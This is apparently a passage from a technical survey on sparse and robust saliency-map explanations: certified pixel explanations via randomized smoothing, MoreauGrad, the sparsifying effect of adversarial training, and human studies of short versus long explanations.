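*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for each pixel, whereas an overlap of 80% doesn't identify which pixels are safe. In every noisy copy, the method marks the top $K$% of pixels as 1 and the rest as 0. It certifies a pixel as important if the probability of a 1 is above 75%, certifies it as unimportant if the probability of a 0 is above 75%, and otherwise abstains. Certified pixels keep their label under any change to the image shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$, which is 0.10 for $\sigma = 0.15$.

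When the map is the plain gradient, this is the same as computing Sparsified SmoothGrad and then applying cut-offs at 75% and 25%. It needs only 100 copies per image, because that is enough to distinguish a nearly unanimous vote from a frequency of 75%. Stricter cut-offs need more copies. When Anani and colleagues raised the cut-off to 95%, all the certification rates fell to zero. Even a unanimous vote among 100 copies can't certify a pixel at that cut-off, because a pixel with a true frequency of 95% has a 0.6% chance of being marked in all of them, and the method allows an error probability of only 0.1%.

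One experiment compared twelve explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images that two of the classifiers had labelled with high confidence. Among maps computed at the level of input pixels, those from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the most certified pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backwards through the network by fixed rules, came second. The other methods based on backpropagation, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, produced maps with close to 0% of pixels certified.

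Under noise, hardly any pixel stays reliably in the top or bottom half of a plain gradient map. RISE is more stable, partly because its maps are coarser. It makes its masks by enlarging a 6 × 6 grid, so neighbouring pixels get similar scores.

A map can have a high certification rate and still be uninformative. If we compute the gradient at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18 instead of at the pixels, nearly all of the map is certified, but only because it is an almost constant grid pattern. Anani and colleagues tiled four pictures of different classes into a square and checked whether the certified important pixels fell on the picture of the class being explained. For these grid patterns, the result was no better than chance.

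A small $K$ can also inflate the rate. A method that ranked pixels at random would leave each pixel out of the top tenth in 90% of the copies. With enough copies, every pixel would be certified unimportant, and the rate would be 100%.

The share of pixels certified important and their location are more informative. With $K = 10\%$, RISE, LRP and a method that slides a blank patch over the image all placed their certified important pixels almost entirely on the correct picture. Deleting such pixels also lowered the network's confidence fastest for RISE and LRP. These maps still contain many more features than a typical loan explanation. The top 5% of a 224 × 224 image is about 2,500 pixels, which a viewer can take in only because they form patches, such as the eye of a fish.

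### MoreauGrad

Zhang and Farnia, in *MoreauGrad*, replaced the average over many noisy copies with a search for one nearby point. For a class score $f$ and an input $x$, the search solves

$$f^{\rho}(x) = \min_{\tilde x}\; f(\tilde x) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert \tilde x - x\rVert^2 .$$

This function of $x$ is called the Moreau envelope of $f$. The search looks for a point with a lower class score, subject to a penalty on its distance from $x$. A larger $\rho$ weakens the penalty. (This $\rho$ is unrelated to the attack size in the certificates.) The explanation is the gradient of the envelope, which equals $(x - \tilde x)/\rho$, so a feature's score is proportional to how far the search moved it.

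If the model ignores a feature, changing that feature adds to the penalty without improving the objective, so its score is exactly zero. For a linear model, the scores are the weights, as with SmoothGrad. In general, if $f$ is differentiable at the point $\tilde x$ that the search finds, the explanation is the gradient of $f$ at $\tilde x$.

Moreau smoothing can keep zeros that Gaussian averaging removes. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 0), MoreauGrad returns exactly (1, 0) for any $\rho$ below 1, because the search stops before the two features tie. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ returns (0.76, 0.24) at the same input. At (0.01, 0), where the features nearly tie, MoreauGrad with $\rho = 1$ also spreads the score, returning (0.505, 0.495).

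**The robustness bound.** The guarantee requires $f$ to be weakly convex, which means that adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$ makes it convex for some finite $\lambda$. If so, and if $0 < \rho < 1/\lambda$, then changing the input by at most $\epsilon$ changes the explanation by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\min\{\rho,\; 1/\lambda - \rho\}} .$$

Weak convexity limits how sharply the function can bend downwards. The function $|x|$ is convex, so it qualifies with $\lambda = 0$, and its MoreauGrad score rises steadily from −1 to 1 between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. But $-|x|$ has a sharp peak that no finite $\lambda$ can make convex, and its score jumps from 1 to −1 at zero for any $\rho$. ReLU networks generally have both kinds of corner, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

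Zhang and Farnia suggest smoothing ReLU networks with Gaussian noise before applying MoreauGrad. They prove that if the network's output changes at a rate of at most $L$, the smoothed network is weakly convex with $\lambda = L/\sigma$. The best choice of $\rho$ is $\sigma/(2L)$, which limits the change in the explanation to $2L\epsilon/\sigma$. The limit for SmoothGrad alone is half as large, $L\epsilon/\sigma$. For ReLU networks, MoreauGrad therefore has no theoretical advantage in robustness over the Gaussian smoothing it depends on.

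Sparse MoreauGrad adds a second penalty, the L1 term $\eta\lVert\tilde x - x\rVert_1$, which is proportional to the total absolute distance between $\tilde x$ and $x$. A feature moves only if moving it lowers the class score by more than $\eta$ per unit. For a linear model with weights (3, 1, 0.2) and $\eta = 0.5$, the feature scores are (2.5, 0.5, 0), the same as soft-thresholding the weights.

For nonlinear models, the L1 term also changes where the search ends. At (1, 0), with $\rho = 2$ and $\eta = 0.3$, Sparse MoreauGrad gives $\max(x_1, x_2)$ the scores (0.5, 0). The ordinary MoreauGrad map is (0.75, 0.25), and subtracting 0.3 from each score and setting the negative result to zero would give (0.45, 0) instead. A group version of the penalty sets the scores of whole blocks of neighbouring pixels to zero together.

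The computation alternates two steps, starting from $\tilde x = x$:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step of size $\gamma$, replacing $\tilde x$ with $\tilde x - \gamma\big(\nabla f(\tilde x) + (\tilde x - x)/\rho\big)$.
2. Soft-threshold the total displacement $\tilde x - x$ by $\gamma\eta$, so that a feature that has moved by less than this returns exactly to its starting value.

This is the proximal gradient method. The first round moves only the features whose plain gradient exceeds $\eta$ in absolute value. Later rounds can add or remove features as the gradient changes. If the network needs Gaussian smoothing, each gradient is an average over noisy copies of the current $\tilde x$. Adding the L1 term does not change the robustness bound.

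Zhang and Farnia attacked the maps of networks trained on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, using the attack from Levine and colleagues. They compared the maps before and after the attack by distance, overlap of the top pixels and structural similarity. MoreauGrad's maps changed less than those of the competing methods, which included SmoothGrad, Sparsified SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. These results measure only the damage done by one search procedure, and a better one might do more.

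It is also unclear whether the theorem applied in these tests. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet networks used softplus, which has no corners, but Zhang and Farnia set $\rho$ by a rule of thumb based on the size of the inputs, without estimating $\lambda$. The maps looked better as $\rho$ rose from 0 to 1 and somewhat worse when it became too large.

The more robust maps were again farther from the plain gradient. The average distance grew steadily with $\rho$ and, over the settings tested, reached values similar to SmoothGrad's. For integrated gradients, the distance was 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on ImageNet. Zhang and Farnia suggest that this distance may be linked to the better robustness and appearance of all these maps.

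### Is SmoothGrad typically dense?

Zhang and Farnia motivate their method with the claim that SmoothGrad "typically leads to a dense interpretation vector". This is an accurate description of SmoothGrad maps for ordinary image networks, but it misleadingly implies that smoothing makes the maps dense. The gradient maps of such networks are already dense before smoothing, as the Gini indices for VGG16 showed.

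"MoreauGrad: Sparse and Robust Interpretation of Neural Networks via Moreau Envelope" argues that SmoothGrad is hard to adapt to produce sparse maps and that gradient methods are difficult to combine with L1 penalties. But soft-thresholding a SmoothGrad map also gives exact zeros and keeps the robustness bound. MoreauGrad may still work better in practice, but a fair test would compare it with a soft-thresholded SmoothGrad map that has the same number of non-zero scores. Sparsified SmoothGrad is a poor substitute for the soft-thresholded map because its averaged marks are dense.

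The claim also assumes that a small group of pixels can determine an image's label. This makes the data sparse, but the network can still be dense, and a sparse map of a dense network leaves out pixels that the network uses.

Zhang and Farnia also use sparse maps to explain mistakes. In one example, a network labels a picture of a petrol pump as a tricycle, and the map highlights a person between two wheels. This plausibly explains the error. Editing the person out and running the network again would test the explanation directly.

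### Why adversarial training shrinks weak weights

If the network itself is dense, another option is to train one that isn't. Chalasani and colleagues explain why adversarial training might do this, starting with models that have a single layer, such as logistic regression. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the loss has the form $g(-y\,w^\top x)$, where $g$ is convex and never decreases. An attacker who may change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$ does the most harm by moving every feature the full distance in the direction that hurts, which depends only on the label and on the sign of the feature's weight. The loss becomes

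$$g\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y\,w^\top x\big).$$

Adversarial training therefore puts a penalty on the sum of absolute weights inside the loss function.

Theorem 3.1 describes the average effect of one training step. Define a feature's strength as $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y\,x_i]$, after centring the feature halfway between its averages in the two classes. Suppose the feature is independent of the others within each class, and its weight is non-zero and has the same sign as $a_i$. With a learning rate of 1, the weight's absolute value then grows on average by at most

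$$\overline{g'}\,\big(|a_i| - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss and is never negative. The bound becomes exact as the weight approaches zero.

In ordinary training $\varepsilon$ is zero, so a small weight grows as long as its feature has any association with the label. For example, if one feature has a strength of 0.5 and another has a strength of 0.05, ordinary training increases both weights from near zero, at rates proportional to those strengths. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ increases the first weight at a rate proportional to 0.4 and shrinks the second. In a training set of 1,000 examples, a feature of pure noise with variance 1 typically has a measured strength of about 0.03 by chance, which is enough for ordinary training to give it some weight.

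But the theorem doesn't predict exact zeros. If a weight is exactly zero, its average step is $\overline{g'}\,a_i$, with or without an attacker. Training moves the weight of a weak feature away from zero and then pushes it back, so the weight tends to hover near zero.

The theorem also covers groups of features that depend on each other, by averaging their strengths using the current weights. In the heartbeat example, the model $x_1 - x_2$ uses a suppressor, $x_2$, whose strength is zero. The two channels aren't independent, so the theorem applies only to the pair, whose average strength is half that of $x_1$. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than this average, the two weights shrink together on average. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect adversarial training to drop the suppressor alone.

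This analysis covers the average of a single training step in a one-layer model. Chalasani and colleagues study the steps because the final weights are much harder to characterise.

### Gini and accuracy in trained models

Chalasani and colleagues then trained logistic regressions on two tabular datasets and neural networks on three image datasets. They compared adversarial training with ordinary training plus an L1 penalty on the weights. They used integrated gradients to explain the models. The table shows changes relative to a model with ordinary training and no penalty.

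| Data | Adversarial: rise in Gini index | Adversarial: loss of accuracy | L1 penalty: rise in Gini index | L1 penalty: loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (table) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |
| Mushrooms (table) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| MNIST digits | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |

On the tabular data, the L1 penalty does about as well as adversarial training, and on the spam data it achieves most of the gain while losing much less accuracy. On the images, adversarial training raises the index by roughly four to fifteen times as much as the L1 penalty does. Results with DeepSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values for neural networks, were similar on the two MNIST datasets.

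What each method penalises can explain the difference between tables and images. In logistic regression, the explanation consists of the weights, so penalising the weights also penalises the explanation. In a deep network, penalising the weights doesn't necessarily penalise the explanation, because the remaining weights can still connect to every pixel. Adversarial training acts on the gradient directly. An attacker who can change every pixel by $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of the loss gradient, so training against this attacker favours gradients with a small L1 norm.

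Lunk and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They study a close relative of adversarial training that adds a penalty for how far an attacker can push the output towards the wrong class. As the data and the network grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. If several classifiers tie, the networks approach one that minimises the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity.

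Whether training favors sparse gradients depends on how the attacker is limited. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the penalty is on the Euclidean length of the gradient. The gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have Euclidean length 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and 2, so only a per-pixel limit favors the sparse one. On CIFAR-10, training against per-pixel attacks made gradients sparser, but training against Euclidean attacks did not, and neither did weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. Even a small $\varepsilon$ in the per-pixel attacks had some effect, with little loss of accuracy.

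Lunk and colleagues measure the sparsity of these gradients with Hoyer's measure, which is 0 when all entries are equal in size and 1 when only one is non-zero. For networks with one hidden layer that told frogs from ships, it was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with their own penalty. Random Gaussian draws would score about 0.21. Ordinary training therefore produced maps more uniform than random noise, and adversarial training made them about as concentrated as noise. In ImageNet networks, most entries moved very close to zero, but very few were exactly zero.

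The penalty is also an average over training images, so each image can have its own small set of pixels. It favours locally sparse networks, and smoothing can make the map of such a network dense again. Lunk and colleagues leave smoothed and integrated gradients of these networks to future work. Chalasani and colleagues' results are some evidence that the gain in sparsity can survive averaging, since integrated gradients also average over many inputs, though along a line rather than in every direction.

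### Sparser maps, different stability, a different model

Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index of the plain gradient rose from 0.49 to 0.68 with adversarial training alone, and to 0.67 with the smoothing added. This is a large gain compared with anything that smoothing the input has achieved, but the maps are still far from sparse. A map with equal scores on 32% of its entries and zeros elsewhere would also have an index of 0.68.

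Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% with adversarial training and to 80.8% with both. The drop was larger on Imagenette, from 96.3% to 66.6%, yet the Gini index barely changed. Adversarial training therefore doesn't guarantee sparser maps, even when it greatly reduces accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, instability relative to changes in the output rose from 2.33 to 2.55 with adversarial training, or to 2.54 with feature-map smoothing as well. This measure divides the change in the map by the change in the output, which adversarial training is designed to reduce. If the change in the map halves and the change in the output falls to a third of its earlier value, the ratio rises by 50% even though the map has become steadier.

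Stability against a deliberate attack on the map is harder to achieve. Levine and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits to resist attacks on its classifications, then attacked its gradient maps. On average, 58.5% of the top quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network and 25% expected by chance. When they trained against attacks on the map itself, adding a penalty for the distance between the maps of the original and altered images, the overlap rose above 80% with only a slight loss of accuracy, though without a certificate.

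This doesn't contradict Chalasani and colleagues' theorem that, for one-layer models, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on unstable explanations. Their penalty uses integrated gradients of the loss between the original and the altered input, which add up to the change in the loss. In these models, the penalty therefore equals the largest increase in the loss that the attacker can cause. It keeps the loss stable, but the ranking of the pixels can still change.

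The maps of a retrained network describe that network, not the original, however sparse or stable they are. The drop in accuracy in the study by Bhusal and colleagues means that, for at least 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images and at least 29% of the Imagenette ones, the ordinary network is right and the adversarially trained one is wrong. The sparse map of one network can't explain the other's decision on these images, because the two make different predictions. Where they do agree, they may still rely on different pixels. Someone choosing which model to deploy can reasonably give up some accuracy for one that is easier to explain, but retraining doesn't help a bank explain why its current model refused a loan last month.

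## Studies of how people use short and long explanations

Researchers who make saliency maps sparser usually hope that people will like the shorter explanations and understand the model better because of them. In experiments, people often prefer short explanations, but the evidence that these improve understanding is weaker. Whether they help depends on the task and on what they leave out.

### Why everyday explanations are selective

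The case for short explanations comes largely from social science. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller reviews research showing that people explain an event by picking a small subset of its many causes. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds that listeners can usually fill in the rest from one or two causes, and argues that AI systems should select causes the same way when there are more than a handful. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) connects this habit to software that emphasises the features with the most weight in a prediction.

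When people select causes, they favour unexpected or abnormal ones as well as large ones. Suppose income has the largest score in a loan model, and an applicant with an ordinary income has just missed a payment. A loan officer explaining the refusal would probably mention the missed payment, while top-1 selection would return income. The argument from everyday explanation therefore supports short lists, but not necessarily the lists that the lasso or top-k selection produces.

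The evidence from these studies also applies less clearly to pictures. *Explainable AI* acknowledges that a visualisation might show many causes at once, and a heatmap does this when its high scores form a few patches.

### Preferences for shorter explanations

*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a study of 130 people who read explanations of automatically scheduled meetings. Half compared explanations of length two with explanations of length three, and the other half compared length two with length four. Both groups clearly preferred the shorter explanations, and the preference was stronger in the group that compared length two with length four.

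*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on the accuracy of their answers. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), extra length added around 10 seconds to response times, and new concepts added around 20. A short explanation that relies on an unfamiliar concept may therefore take more effort than a longer one in familiar terms.

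People can also be comfortable with an explanation that doesn't tell them enough. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed accounts of the data behind an AI system, and participants found the summaries more comfortable. But when the details appeared step by step, participants took in far more information and reported about as much mental effort as those who read summaries. Showing all the details at once did not reliably improve participants' critiques.

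### Ratings of saliency maps by 65 students

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps for test images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, the students saw maps from three networks: one trained ordinarily, one trained adversarially, and one trained adversarially with smoothing of its internal feature maps. Each student rated 60 maps in random order without knowing which network produced which map.

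The students rated two statements from 1 to 5: that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision (sufficiency), and that they trusted the classification based on the explanation (trust). At the end, they compared the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

| Network | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
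| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Wilcoxon tests, which compare paired ratings, gave p-values below $10^{-10}$ for every pair of networks. Analyses of variance across all three networks gave F-statistics of 200 for sufficiency and 194 for trust, both with p-values below $10^{-69}$.

These p-values exaggerate the evidence. If each student had contributed one value per network, an F-statistic of 200 would give a p-value of about $10^{-47}$, so the analysis must have treated several ratings from the same student as independent. Chance is still unlikely to explain the gap of about one point between the ordinary network and the other two. The gap in trust between the two adversarially trained networks is only 0.06 points, too small to matter much even if it is real.

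Sparsity does not explain why students preferred the third network's maps, which on both datasets were slightly less sparse by the Gini index than those from adversarial training alone. Students described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy and complained that the adversarially trained network's maps were incomplete and missed structure around the object. They seem to have wanted less clutter and a recognisable shape.

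The students' ratings can't show that a map is faithful, because the students couldn't check what the network used. One comment praised the smoothed network's maps for matching the object better, but a network can rely on something other than the object. If a network recognised ships by the water around them, for example, a faithful map would highlight the water, and a viewer who expected the ship to be highlighted might give it a low rating.

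The ratings also compare maps of different networks, so they don't show which map best explains any one network. The ordinary network was the most accurate of the three, but the students trusted its classifications least.

### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the number of features in a model and measured how people used it. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments.

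The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model to help them. The others guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately.

But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Doing so would have helped on ordinary apartments, where people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but worse estimates than the model alone.

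The experiment also tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by \$700,000. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The number of features had no strong effect on how much people corrected it. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave similar results.

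In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who starts at \$1 million, sees a prediction of \$1.4 million and settles on \$1.2 million has moved halfway. People moved about as far with the visible two-feature model as with the hidden eight-feature one. This time, seeing the coefficients didn't make people worse at correcting mistakes.

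Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartments. They tested this on another 800 people, using only the two-feature model, and warned some of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less if they weren't warned, but there was no significant difference among those who were. Even an explanation with two features can therefore distract people from an obvious problem with the input.

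Longer explanations still had drawbacks. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them and made the least accurate estimates on ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the pattern appeared in both experiments.

These results are a good reason to build a two-feature model if it predicts as well as an eight-feature one. They are less informative about shortening explanations of an existing model, because no participant saw an eight-feature model with six of its coefficients missing.

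*CoAX* (2026) varied the number of features in experiments on simulated users. As they saw more features of each case, the simulated users understood the AI less well without explanations, but better when given a score for each feature. Real people may tire of long lists sooner than simulated users do.

### When a short explanation leaves out too much

Shortening an explanation can remove information that people need. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained text classifiers to select 10% to 50% of the words in a film review and classify it from those words alone. Crowd workers saw only the selected words and guessed whether the model had called the review positive or negative.

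The workers were right 61% of the time when they saw the selected 10% of the words, and 63% when they saw the same number of random words. Accuracy improved with longer selections and began to level off at around 40% of the text. Most earlier studies on the same reviews had used 10–30%.

The small deficit at 10% doesn't show that the selected words were worse than random ones. The paper reports a significant difference in the average label that workers chose, not in how often they were right. The task also tests understanding of the review more than understanding of the model. The model had classified all 100 reviews correctly, so workers could match its answer by working out the reviewer's opinion.

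Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguished between simplifying an explanation by reducing its soundness (how truthfully each part describes the system) and by reducing its completeness (how much of the system it covers). They tested both with a music recommender that chose songs using 100 decision trees. The least sound explanation replaced these trees with a rule about a single song feature, much like a very sparse surrogate. The more complete explanations added details such as an overview of the whole process and more of the listeners whose tastes the system had used.

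In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, 17 people without a computer science background each listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had chosen those songs. The researchers scored each person's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones. Three of the four highest scores came from the group whose explanations were both the most sound and the most complete. The researchers had expected medium explanations to work best, but most people who received them had low scores.

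The single-feature rule made people suspicious. One participant couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing in the explanation but energy never did, and the three lowest trust scores came from this group. People who saw the full decision trees but little else about the system also had some of the worst scores, so detail alone didn't solve the problem. These results are suggestive at best, because each group had only four or five people. Completeness in this study also meant more kinds of information, not just more features.

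A short explanation can also be too persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested several kinds of explanation for answers from language models. People who were unsure whether they could solve the problem themselves were most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short summary of the model's reasoning. The summaries were prose, not lists of features, but a brief list of plausible features could mislead people in a similar way.

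### Whether smoothed maps help people predict a model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether saliency maps teach people how a model behaves. In their experiments, 1,150 participants studied images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's output on new images without maps. One control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture regardless of the model. The table gives accuracy relative to people who saw no maps, combined over three sessions, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

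| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the first task, the model relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass, and SmoothGrad helped people more than the plain gradient did. Clearer patches probably explain this improvement more than sparsity does, because smoothing barely changed the Gini index of the ImageNet maps that Zhou and colleagues measured. On the ImageNet task, where the model had misclassified half of the images, none of the six methods helped.

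Colin and colleagues named SmoothGrad the most useful method overall, although GradCAM had a slightly higher average over the three tasks (1.11 against 1.09). They also found that standard measures of faithfulness didn't predict which maps would help people. Measures of visual complexity better predicted when maps would fail. This somewhat supports using simpler maps, but visual complexity depends on where the scores are as well as how many are large.

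Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people maps from SmoothGrad or GradCAM, or artificial maps designed to be simple and to point strongly to the answer. None of the maps significantly improved people's ability to choose between models or predict how a model would respond to changed inputs, though they did help people describe the models more accurately. Since even the artificial maps didn't significantly improve choices or predictions, making a real map sparser may not be enough to improve them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence from user studies as mixed, with some explanation formats helping people predict a model's behavior and others having no effect or a negative one.

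### What auditors and debuggers need

The main reply to the argument from everyday explanation is that some people need the causes a short list leaves out. A rejected loan applicant may want only the two or three factors most worth changing, but a compliance officer checking whether the model used gender needs to know about even a small influence. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) use a similar pair of examples in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* and tested the difference experimentally.

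Their participants worked through imaginary medical scenarios about aliens, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. Each person saw one type of feature score. The scores were as faithful as possible, either with no other requirement or with the requirement that they also be sparse, robust or both. The researchers excluded people who failed comprehension checks, which left 156 participants, with a median of 10 per group.

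In one task, people had to decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis. The trait's influence was often small, with a score of 0.05. People with the unrestricted faithful scores did significantly better than every other group. Many learned to check whether the trait's score was exactly zero. One participant with sparse scores doubted the explanation after noticing that the trait scored zero even in training examples where the doctor had used it.

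The zero test works only if a zero score means the model ignored the feature. Soft-thresholding and top-k selection can give a zero score to a feature the model used, so an auditor needs to know how the explanation's zeros arose.

Sparse scores had an advantage only under time pressure, in another task where participants predicted a diagnosis by combining an alien's measurements with the feature scores. Among the better-performing half of each group, about five people per group, those with sparse scores did better than those with unrestricted ones, but there was no significant difference among all participants. In a third task, about how a risk score would respond to a changed measurement, people with robust scores did significantly better than people with sparse ones. But many people with robust scores ignored them and worked out the pattern from the training examples, perhaps because the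 scores hardly changed from case to case.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, argues for a similar view, that how complete an explanation has to be depends on the task. Debugging is one example. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design apartments that fooled their model because they had seen its large coefficient for bathrooms. If a short explanation had left that coefficient out, the error would have been harder to find.

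Participants in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who only had to estimate prices, did worse at spotting the same error when the coefficients were visible. The researchers suggest hiding a model's details until the user asks for them, which would spare most users the distraction and still let someone debugging the model see the full list of coefficients.
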